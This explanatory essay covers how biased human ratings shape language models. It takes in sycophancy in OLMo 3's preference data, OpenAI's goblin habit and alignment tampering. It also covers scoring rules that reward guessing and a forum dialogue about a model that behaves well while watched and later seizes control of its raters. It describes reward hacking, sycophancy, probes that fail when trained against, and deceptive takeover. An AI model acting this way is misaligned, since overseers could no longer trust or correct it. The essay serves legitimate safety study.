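Filtering requires a sign that marks the bad items. Dropping inconsistent raters, for example, does nothing about a bias that raters hold consistently.

The individual pairs in OLMo 3's preference data show almost no sign that they would teach a model to give in to users. For about half the pairs, the developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write every chosen response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write every rejected response. Blank and colleagues found that the large model abandons correct answers under pressure 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. DPO raised OLMo 3's own rate from 12% to 32%. Yet when exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

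The model seems to learn from the overall difference between the two writers. When Blank and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the rate fell to 0.6%. They estimate that a developer could delete over 70% of the dataset without reducing the sycophancy. They suggest pairing responses from models that are about equally sycophantic, which would correct the process.

Related experiments concern *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text is unrelated to the trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), paraphrases written by a model that liked dolphins passed on that preference. The effect was about 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and 18 when it contradicted the preference. Strict content filtering did not stop it. The paper suggests recording which model wrote each piece of data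 and testing that model for unwanted traits.

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that tracing the influence of individual examples does not reliably find the responsible ones. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), by contrast, presents a method that identifies and blocks such traits without harming performance on the task. Its tests used planted preferences for animals, so whether the method would work on a habit like OLMo 3's is an open question.

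### OpenAI's goblins

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traced a harmless habit through several generations of models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not especially alarm the company.

Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had selected a playful personality called "Nerdy". This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses had, on average, nearly 80 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses.

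The instruction to use playful language in the Nerdy system prompt partly explained the pattern. To find the other causes, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that didn't. Although no crowd of raters had asked for these creatures, a reward that the company had designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned them in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

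OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The company then reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on those examples mentioned creatures more often, and those mentions could enter the next set of examples. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

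Zhao and colleagues studied this kind of spread in 120 small fine-tuned models, some of which they trained to mention goblins under a fixed system prompt. Habits learned under a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while those learned under prompts that moved the model further from its default character tended not to. They also tested a training penalty on changes to the model's behaviour under a reference prompt. In a separate experiment on cheating at tasks, the penalty cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, without losing the gains in accuracy.

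OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and made three further corrections.

| Correction | What OpenAI had to know | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the reward that favoured creatures | Which of many rewards was responsible | Creature words already in the training data |
| Filtering creature words from the data | Which words to look for | Models already trained on the data |
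| Instruction in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Which words to forbid | The habit itself |

GPT-5.5 still had the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins because its training began before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Removing the reward and filtering the data could help only later models, so OpenAI relied on an instruction in the prompt for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

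This case was easy to correct for two reasons. A word search could find the goblins, although OpenAI had to recognise that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The company had also designed the faulty reward itself, so it could remove the source of the habit by switching the reward off. If raters had caused the habit by choosing playful answers, they would have kept choosing them after the correction.

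### When a model's outputs shape its own ratings

Raters usually compare answers written by the model in training, so the model's habits can also influence the preference data. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) call this problem *alignment tampering* in their paper of the same name, though the model need not intend it.

Researchers trained a model to produce good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, only the chosen answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. A survey of people showed a similar pattern, with figures of 36.05% and 1.31%.

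When judging two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But a reward model trained on its rankings learned to score answers with the keyword higher, and reinforcement learning raised the share of answers containing it from 19.4% to 100%. Selecting the best of several answers also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and self-preservation.

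The bias can also pass to a model that never linked quality with the keyword. When Hahm and colleagues trained two such models against a reward model built from the skewed data, one model's use of the keyword rose from 10% to 21.4% and the other's from 11% to 15%. In another test, the bias appeared when only 5% of the pairs favoured the keyword.

The corrections that reduced the bias also reduced the gains in quality. A reward model called WARM produced answers that beat the original model's more than 90% of the time, but every answer contained the keyword. Two other designs limited the keyword to at most 59% and 67% of answers, but their answers won only 64% and 70% of the time, respectively. Collecting new rankings on the improved model's outputs suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality also improved less.

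Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias, and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. The goblin case shows that a model's outputs can carry a habit into later training data, but there the reward itself favoured the creature words. If the link does arise in ordinary training, careful raters would not keep the bias out, because the judge in the experiment chose the better answers and those answers carried the bias.

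### What remains after the correction

If the pharmacy's rating process stays the same, the flaw can return in the next model, because each new batch of ratings will still favour immediate doses. The flaw will also return if an engineer later drops the penalty, or changes the strength of training without recalculating the penalty. A correction at one stage can also miss what other stages contribute, so Yang and colleagues recommend curating data throughout the training pipeline.

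The correction does not help people who never deal with the model. If nurses do rate women as less urgent than men with the same symptoms, a sex-neutral triage model will not change how those nurses treat the patients they assess themselves.

A correction can also remove the evidence of the flaw. A hospital that had only the sex-neutral triage model would see almost no gap between men's and women's scores, and so would have less reason to examine its triage. Keeping the original labels and the uncorrected model preserves that evidence.

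Training against a detector can also make the detector less accurate. In the experiment with the forbidden file, Fel and colleagues used a probe of the model's internal activity to penalise opening the file, and the model stopped. In one version, training could also alter the activity that the probe measured, and the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% (chance is 50%). When the probe's score affected only the reward, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. A newly trained probe reached at least 97% in every version, so the information was still present in the model's activity, but a team that relied on the old probe could have missed it if the model started opening the file again.

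### When a quick correction is enough

None of this matters much if the process has already stopped producing the flaw. Suppose a week-long courier strike leads customers to give good kettles one star. The shop can delete that week's complaints about delivery and keep its rating form, because the strike is over and the other ratings are sound.

The instruction in Codex was adequate for a similar reason. The habit was harmless, a short list of words described it well, and OpenAI had already removed the reward that caused it. The instruction only had to work until a model trained without that reward replaced GPT-5.5.

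## What happens when the instructions, the raters or the institution change?

Changing the target for the care programme's software was a correction to the process. The preference datasets also suggest that the choice of raters and instructions matters, but they differ in too many ways to show which difference was responsible. Several teams have run more controlled tests by changing one part of the process and comparing the resulting labels.

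### Examples in the instructions

Crowdworkers write the questions for many tests of language understanding after reading a short task description and a few sample questions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets made this way. On average, 73% of the sample questions in a set of instructions shared one wording pattern, and about 61% of the questions that workers wrote had the same pattern. In one dataset, meant to test whether models know how long events last, all three examples in the instructions began with "how long", as did 88% of the questions in the test set.

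The team tested whether "how long" is simply the natural way to ask by having ten graduate students write questions under instructions with and without examples. The phrase appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. In a second task, about working out whom a passage refers to, "What is the name" appeared in 32% and 8%. Ten people are too few for precise figures, but the drop was large in both tasks.

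Adding examples to the instructions does not reliably help. In one set of 14 examples, 43% shared a pattern, and workers used that pattern in 74% of the training questions. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of examples.

The team used small models from around 2020, so the effect on models is now mostly of historical interest. One model, trained only on questions such as "How many yards", scored 75.7 out of 100 on questions of that form and 31.8 on others. Trained on the full dataset, which included other wordings, it scored 76.0 and 78.9. The study also looked at people who write questions, not people who choose between answers. A rating guide whose only worked example shows a brisk, direct answer winning might steer raters in the same way, but the team did not test this.

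### A personal opinion or a written rule

Instructions can have raters give their own opinions or apply somebody else's rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach *descriptive* and the second *prescriptive* in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

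| Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. The middle row, the most useful for anyone writing instructions, shows that asking about "criteria" and adding a short definition did not improve agreement. The raters seem to have fallen back on their own views. A single line telling raters to be objective probably won't improve agreement either.

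Which approach is better depends on the purpose. A social media company needs models that apply its policy consistently, while a researcher studying opinion needs the raters' own views. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets follow neither approach, so they capture neither a clear range of views nor a consistent rule. A written rule also makes disagreement easier to interpret, because either a rater misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap.

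The 94% agreement shows that the labels were reliable, but the experiment had no separate measure of hatefulness to check whether they were valid. The guidelines moved the decision from the raters to whoever wrote the rules, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this can shut out minority views if the people concerned have no part in the writing. But outsiders can read a written rule and object to it, which they can't do with the private standards of twenty raters.

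Even the 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, can't cover every case.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they applied to each item. If the pharmacy's raters kept citing "prefer complete answers" when they chose the immediate dose, the chain would know which guideline to rewrite. It would have to treat the record with some caution, since Wu's participants readily justified choices they had never made.

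### Scores or comparisons

The rating format can change which answer wins. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected judgments of answers from Alpaca 7B, an early open chatbot, in two formats. In one, people scored each answer from 1 to 7. In the other, they picked the better of two answers or declared a tie. The team then used the scores to infer a verdict for each pair. The two formats gave the same verdict in only 41% of 500 comparisons. If the verdicts had been unrelated, with the same proportions of wins and ties, they would have matched about 33% of the time.

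Most of these disagreements were partial. In 45% of the comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while in 14% the formats produced opposite winners. Some of the disagreement between formats is probably ordinary disagreement between people, which was high in this study whatever the format. But the format also seems to change what people attend to. In one pair, people who compared the answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored them marked the dense answer down for its density.

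Bansal and colleagues also trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, using judgments from GPT-3.5 because human judgments were too expensive to collect in bulk. For each of 553 new prompts, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People then judged the chosen answers against answers from an older OpenAI model, again in both formats. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

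| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Scores | 5.3 | 5.0 |

All these models are long out of date, and the difference in the last column is too small to mean much. But the top row still matters to anyone who changes a rating form. If a team switches from scores to comparisons and then tests the new model with comparisons, it will see a gain of 11 points, when it would have seen a gain of only 4 by testing with scores.

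### Teaching raters what the algorithm assumes

RLHF assumes that raters choose what they want. When they compare clips of a robot or a game, it usually assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people often judge whether the player made good decisions instead.

Suppose a delivery vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal, which is five moves away. In clip A it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. In clip B it makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. Clip A has the higher total, but it leaves the vehicle eight moves from the goal, so the best possible final score is 40. After clip B it is still 45. Clip A therefore has a *regret* of 5, the amount by which the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones, and clip B has a regret of 0. A rater who prefers B is judging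 sensibly, but an algorithm built on the assumption that raters compare total reward will draw the wrong conclusion from that choice.

Researchers usually respond by looking for a more realistic assumption. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried instead to change the raters' behaviour to fit the assumption. Their participants learned the point values of a game like this one and then compared clips. Some saw the total reward or the regret beside each clip. Others were taught to calculate one of these measures, or answered a reworded question.

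| Change | People per group | Shift towards judging by total reward | Shift towards judging by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figure beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach raters to calculate it | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach it in one game, collect choices in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small | Not detectable |

The ordinary question was "Which path do you prefer?" In the reworded versions, raters were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". Rewording the question takes almost no effort, and it achieved the least.

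Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that raters would judge each clip by its outcome, including luck. The question had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly shifted raters towards judging the quality of decisions. A developer who rewrites a form therefore needs to test how the new wording affects raters.

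Raters may have failed to apply what they learned about regret to a second game because regret is hard to calculate. Those who had to learn it and then a new game reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained raters already leaned towards judging by regret, so there was also less room for improvement.

In most of the experiments, the algorithm learned a better reward function from the altered choices than from ordinary ones. The one exception involved raters who had learned to judge by total reward. Their choices matched the algorithm's assumption much more closely than those of untrained raters, yet the algorithm learned a worse reward function from them.

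Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They can claim this in their game because they gave every participant the same table of points. Nobody has such a table for good medical advice, and a course that teaches raters how to judge may also teach them what to value. The team cites experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

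For chatbots, the method matters most in long tasks. When a rater compares two single answers, total reward and regret usually lead to the same choice. They can lead to different choices when the rater judges a sequence of steps, such as an agent's work on software.

### Choices made in a hurry

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked participants to pick films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly gave each stranger a name that suggested the participant's own group or a different one, and randomly made some participants choose in a rush. People favoured recommendations from their own group, especially when rushed. The researchers then trained one recommender on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and the one trained on rushed choices ranked the other group's recommendations lower.

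Their mathematical model shows how a small bias turns into a consistent ranking. The chance that a user chooses an option worth u to them is the logistic function of u if the option comes from their own group, and of u × (1 − b) if it comes from another group. The bias b is larger when people hurry. Suppose two options are each worth 1, and b is 0.2 for unhurried choices and 0.6 for hurried ones (these numbers are invented). The user chooses the own-group option 73% of the time, hurried or not, and the other option 69% of the time when unhurried and 60% when hurried.

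An algorithm that sorts by predicted clicks will always put the own-group option first in both cases. When the options differ in value, the larger bias matters more, because the other group's option has to be much better to rank first. The algorithm also pools data across people, so unbiased users may get a biased ranking. People read lists from the top, so the options at the bottom lose further clicks.

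The Facebook audit that Kleinberg and colleagues describe comes from the same paper and found a sizable effect. When users rated how much they wanted to see posts, own-group posts in the bottom quarter ranked nearly as high on average as other-group posts in the second quarter. Users also reported that they scroll through posts more automatically than they choose friends. The film experiment is still better evidence that haste causes the bias because it used random assignment, though it tested films, not chatbot answers.

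### Tests that reward guessing

Institutions, like raters, shape the training signal. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models by their scores on well-known tests, so the people who write the scoring rules influence what models learn to do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that these rules are one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

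Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer, and the scoring rule gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess then earns 0.3 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. If each wrong answer loses L points, a guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 × L on average.

| Penalty for an error (L) | Confidence needed for a guess to pay | Average score of a guess at 30% confidence | Better choice |
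|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.30 | Guess |
| 0.25 | 20% | +0.125 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | "I don't know" |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | "I don't know" |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | "I don't know" |

If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses L points, a guess made with confidence p has an expected score of zero when p = (1 − p) × L. A test designer who wants answers only above a confidence of t should therefore deduct t / (1 − t) points for an error.

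Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, is graded by a model, and its scale may still place an honest admission of ignorance below a passable answer with invented facts. Marking down wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT once used. The team's addition is to state the penalty in the question itself. Designers then don't have to agree on a single penalty, and one model can do well under all of them by adjusting how readily it answers.

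*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice and says "I don't know" if the two answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would leave it out. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where it helped by choosing the better of the two answers.

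This shows that the scoring rule can change which version of a model looks better. It doesn't show how a model would turn out if its developer had used the new rule throughout training. The experiment also exposed overconfidence, which a scoring rule can reveal but not fix. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, worse than if they had refused every question. They had been told the penalty for an error but still overestimated how likely they were to be right.

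Test designers have adopted the proposal only in part. Some newer tests subtract a point for each error. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) rescored 12 existing tests with a measure that accounts for abstaining, and on half of the tests, all six models scored below zero. But Kalai and colleagues still found in their 2026 paper that most popular tests favour guessing. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a web post on the research, OpenAI argues that a few extra tests will not be enough while the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses.

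There is also no settled way to count an abstention. *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks* calculated the hallucination rate across 3,950 responses from five models. The rate ranged from 8.9% to 31.3%, depending on the rule for counting abstentions, refusals and responses that the judge found unclear.

Better scoring would not stop the errors from arising. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a model trained only to continue text will have an error rate on facts at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should invent an answer for at least about a fifth of birthdays. Later training can teach the model to admit ignorance, and the scoring rule affects whether a developer has a reason to train it that way.

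### Raters who cannot check the answer

A penalty for errors works only if the grader can recognise an error. Factual tests have an answer key, but a rater comparing two chatbot answers often has only the answers themselves. The crowdworkers whom Sharma and colleagues asked to judge misconceptions did worse on the harder ones, and instructing them to prefer the truth would not have helped them identify it. Similarly, if the pharmacy wrote "choose the safer answer" at the top of its form, a rater who didn't know that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys would still choose the immediate dose, believing it was safer.

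More information would help such a rater. The chain could hire people who know medicines, allow time to look things up, or find out later what happened to customers. It could also supply a critic model like the one McAleese and colleagues built for code, if it accepts some false alarms. All of these cost more than adding a sentence to the form.

Some writers think the problem becomes far more serious as models become more capable. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a forum dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that raters make systematic errors and that a powerful system which perfectly maximised their ratings would kill them. Tyre asks why a slightly wrong reward should be catastrophic. Wentworth answers that a slight error everywhere would be tolerable, but that in many situations ratings are far from what people want. Even in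 ordinary life, people misjudge what makes them happy, as when they remember the rides at a theme park and forget most of the queuing.

Whenever the ratings and the real goal diverge in training, a model that aims at the ratings gets more reward than one that aims at the goal, so training favours aiming at the ratings. Once in use, a model that does this may have options that never came up in training, such as controlling what the raters see or the software that stores their verdicts.

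Tyre is only partly persuaded, because raters would heavily penalise any attempt to seize control of them during training, and the model might keep some of the aversion it learned. Wentworth replies that a model which understood its training could avoid seizing control during training, because the real raters would mark it down, and still do it later when they no longer could. Tyre also doubts that GPT-4 plans towards a single target, and thinks it looks more like a large collection of rules of thumb. Wentworth expects more general systems to rely more on planning.

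Readers of the dialogue disputed the mathematics. The rating can be written as a true value V plus an error X. One commenter pointed out that if extreme values of V are more common than extreme errors, the top-rated outcomes will mostly be good. Another objected that this assumes the error is independent of the value, whereas in unfamiliar situations the rating may stop tracking the value at all. The first commenter agreed that independence was the weakest assumption.

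The experiments on instructions, formats and time limits cannot settle this, because they involved modest training and raters who mostly understood what they were judging. But they do support Wentworth's premise that ratings are a rough proxy, since changing the form alone changed many verdicts.

Tyre then asks whether the danger would disappear if raters knew everything. Wentworth thinks it mostly would, except that the model might still generalise wrongly and pursue good ratings instead of people's happiness, since the two would always have coincided in training. Tyre suggests a weaker condition, that raters can see everything the model knows. Wentworth says this might be enough, but that developers who could read a model so well would have better ways to shape it than ratings.

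## How should one decide where the correction goes, and who may decide it?

The best place to correct a fault is not always its source, which may be expensive to change, belong to somebody else, or have already stopped producing the fault. Seven questions can help decide where to make the correction.

| Question | Favours changing the process | Favours correcting the model or the data |
|---|---|---|
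| Where did the fault arise? | In the instructions, the form, the choice of target or a professional practice | In training, as when the pharmacy's assistant failed to learn sound ratings about pregnancy |
| Does the process also act on people directly? | Yes: doctors choose whom to test for a heart attack with or without a model | No: contractors rate drafts for a single project |
| How many later models will use the signal? | Many | One, or none because the cause has gone, like the courier strike |
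| Is there an independent standard? | No: relabelling would replace one opinion with another | Yes: someone can correct the labels against test results or later events |
| Is it an error or a contested value? | Contested value: people need a fair way to settle the rule | Error: any repair that removes it will do |
| How urgent is the harm? | It builds up slowly | People are getting dangerous answers today |
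| Who controls each point? | The hospital that trained the model also runs the triage desk | The hospital bought the model and can change only its prompt |

The answers can conflict. A dangerous model output needs a repair within hours, while a signal that will be used to train ten more models needs a change to the process that produces it, which may take a year.

A standard that seems independent may also come from the process under suspicion. Compas is a program that US judges and parole officers have used to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica concluded in 2016 that it was biased against Black people, according to Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair*. Comparing its predictions with later arrests and retraining it on the results would preserve the bias, according to Prospect's *How to make better algorithms*, because Black men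 in the US are more likely than White men to be arrested for the same crimes.

Different organisations often control different parts of the process. A developer can change a reward overnight, but a contractor may set the raters' pay and pace, and only a hospital can change its triage policy. Whoever finds the fault may only be able to report it.

### A cost comparison

Some of these considerations fit into a simple sum. The rule below is an illustration, not an established method, and its figures are invented. Changing the process pays if

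P < n × C + H

P is the cost of changing the process, C is the cost of correcting one model, and n is the number of models that will learn from the signal. H is the harm that changing the process would prevent outside the models.

Suppose a chain of clinics wants an assistant to answer messages about coughs and sore throats. Most of these infections are viral, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. The clinics' doctors rate the assistant's draft replies and tend to prefer those that offer antibiotics, just as they tend to prescribe antibiotics to patients who expect them.

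New guidelines, training for the doctors and quick tests for bacterial infection would cost $60,000. Correcting a model with a penalty and checking that the penalty works would cost $15,000 per model, and the chain expects to train three models over the next few years. In that period, the new guidelines and tests would also prevent 1,200 needless prescriptions in the consulting room. The chain values the harm from side effects and resistant bacteria at $25 per prescription, or $30,000 in all.

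Leaving the process alone would therefore cost 3 × $15,000 + $30,000, or $75,000. That is more than the $60,000 it would cost to change the process, so the chain should change it. If the chain expects to train only one model, the total falls to $45,000 and correcting the model is cheaper. With two models, the options cost the same.

The answer also depends on who does the calculation. A software company that trains the three models but does not treat the patients would save only $45,000 in corrections if the doctors changed their habits. It would therefore leave those habits alone, even though changing them is worth the cost once the benefit to patients is included.

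The rule assumes that both corrections work. If training the doctors has only a 70% chance of changing their habits, the expected saving over three models is $52,500, which no longer covers the cost of the change. If the penalty misses some needless recommendations, the harm from those should be added to the right-hand side, which strengthens the case for changing the process. The calculation also leaves out fairness. A hospital whose nurses rated women as less urgent than equally ill men would have a reason to end that practice, whatever it cost to correct the model.

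### Which correction should come first?

One position is that the human process should be corrected before the model. Logg (2019), in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, defends it with the case of Amazon's hiring software, which learned from people's past hiring decisions and was biased against women. Logg compares blaming the software to blaming a mirror for showing a bruise. Throwing away the mirror does not heal the bruise, and it may delay treatment and make the next bruise harder to notice. Blaming the software also lets the managers who made the hiring decisions escape responsibility for them.

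The comparison is persuasive about where the bias began, but it understates the model's effects. Training can turn a slight bias into a strong one, as the theory of sycophancy shows, and a hiring model in use rejects applicants. A company that kept using such a model while it reformed its managers would add to the harm.

The opposite position is to correct the model first, because that is quicker and easier to test. Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compares the care-programme study with an earlier experiment in which he and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered job advertisements with invented CVs. Some CVs had names common among Black Americans and others had names common among White Americans. The experiment took months of faxing and a bank of telephone numbers with voicemail. CVs with White-sounding names got 50% more calls for interview,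 but the result did not show that any particular firm was at fault. The audit of the care programme's software, by contrast, was a statistical analysis of existing records.

The repairs differed as much as the audits. Mullainathan reports that training people against unconscious bias has a modest effect at best, whereas the researchers and the manufacturer each built a corrected version of the software. He concedes that better algorithms will not remove structural bias from society. They also need regulation that did not exist at the time, with stored training data and skilled auditors. In Communications of the ACM, he says that a biased algorithm should make people worry even more about the human decisions already being made.

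The care programme was easy to correct, however, because the developer had chosen the wrong target and could choose another. Mullainathan draws a similar distinction using a family portrait from his childhood, in which the faces barely showed because the equipment had been calibrated for white skin. Such equipment is much easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people.

The argument that software is easier to change than people is much stronger for a hospital than for a rating project. Doctors and hiring managers are hard to change because they have their own careers, habits and employers. A developer has more influence over raters, who work from a form that the developer wrote. In the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement among raters.

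A third position is to correct the model first and then the process. The developer limits the harm with a quick correction to the model, changes the process, trains a new model on the new signal and then checks whether the first correction is still needed. OpenAI began this way with GPT-4o, when it made quick repairs and then promised to revise how it collected feedback. Changing the process takes longer but protects the users of later models and anyone the process affects directly, and the quick correction protects current users in the meantime.

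The slow repair of the human process may never happen, because complaints stop once the model is corrected. It helps to measure the fault before the correction hides it. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes one role of computing as a diagnostic that measures a social problem precisely. A hospital that kept its uncorrected triage model would have such a measurement to use in judging any later reform.

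When a faulty model is already in use and the process will continue, the best default is to correct the model first and then the process. Before release, the model harms nobody while the developer waits, so the process can be corrected first. If the clinics will train only one model, correcting the process may take more effort than it saves.

### By what standard is a human process flawed?

The antibiotics case is easy because medicine supplies a standard. In many other cases the only stated aim is to align the model with human values, which gives little guidance. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an *empty signifier*, a term that groups with different aims can all support because it has no fixed meaning. Hardly anyone objects to aligned AI, but a developer who writes instructions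 and hires raters has to decide which behaviour counts as aligned, and therefore whose values to use.

Kirk and colleagues separate two decisions. The first is whether to ask raters about something broad, such as which answer is better, or something specific, such as which is more honest. The second is whether to define the term in detailed guidelines or leave its meaning to the raters. Röttger and colleagues call these two options prescriptive and descriptive labelling. For its LaMDA project, for example, Google defined safety in detail from its own principles. In its early work, Anthropic named helpfulness and harmlessness as goals but mostly let crowdworkers decide what the words meant.

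These decisions affect what a developer can call a mistake. If the clinics' guidelines said not to offer antibiotics for viral infections, a doctor who preferred a draft that offered them broke the rule. If the clinics asked only which draft was better, they can call the doctor's answer wrong only by applying a standard they never gave the doctor. Some projects are unclear about this from the start. Kirk and colleagues cite an OpenAI paper on summarising text that calls the evaluation of a summary subjective and, on the same page, describes disagreement about it as "noise".

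Leaving the definition to raters can hide who holds the power, even though it may look democratic. The raters are often a few crowdworkers in the United States, or internet users with time to spare, and their reading of "harmless" then applies to people all over the world. Kirk and colleagues ask developers to state which approach they are using, but don't say which is right.

Even a perfectly representative group could have bad preferences. *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes that preferences may be prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating. It treats them as evidence about how a model should behave, not as the final standard. Developers then need a procedure for distinguishing legitimate differences of value from preventable harm.

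Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a test for unequal treatment that applies equally to people and software. A decision process fails if it favours members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, even if nobody intended this or considered group membership. A hospital can therefore hold its nurses and its model to the same standard, but somebody still has to decide what makes two people similar. The care programme's software treated Black and White patients much alike when similarity was judged by future cost, but not when it was judged by illness.

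### May a developer overrule its raters?

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the answer depends on the raters' role. Raters can extend the developer's own judgment to more cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. The table divides evidence into facts and public opinion because they require different raters.

| Role | Whom to hire | Suitable question | May the developer overrule them? |
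|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Yes, freely |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Yes, on better evidence |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Yes, on better evidence of what the community thinks |
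| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not merely because it disagrees |

Coyne finds all three roles in published work. InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them. In an early project, Anthropic's researchers did not select raters for agreement and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, so Coyne classes this approach as evidence. *Jury learning*, in which a developer chooses which groups decide a label and in what proportion, comes closest to authority.

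Many projects defeat their own purpose by mixing raters' roles. A company that wants to know what the public finds offensive should not drop raters for disagreeing with its staff. Vague instructions cause a similar problem, because some raters will guess at company policy while others give their own opinion.

Coyne would therefore split a rating into separate questions and treat each according to its type. In the clinics, whether a drug works against a virus is a question of fact, and the chain may overrule its doctors based on clinical trials. Coyne would mostly leave questions of style, such as whether the assistant sounds warm or formal, to the company. The third type is a trade-off, such as whether to prescribe an antibiotic that would help a patient slightly but add to resistance that harms others. Reasonable people may still disagree about that even when they know all the facts. Coyne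 thinks raters cannot supply evidence for an answer in such cases, so either the company decides openly or a representative group decides for it.

Splitting the questions leaves open how to weigh the answers against one another. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters to judges, who have to use discretion when principles conflict. But a judge usually gives reasons, while a rater's click doesn't record which principle the rater put first or why.

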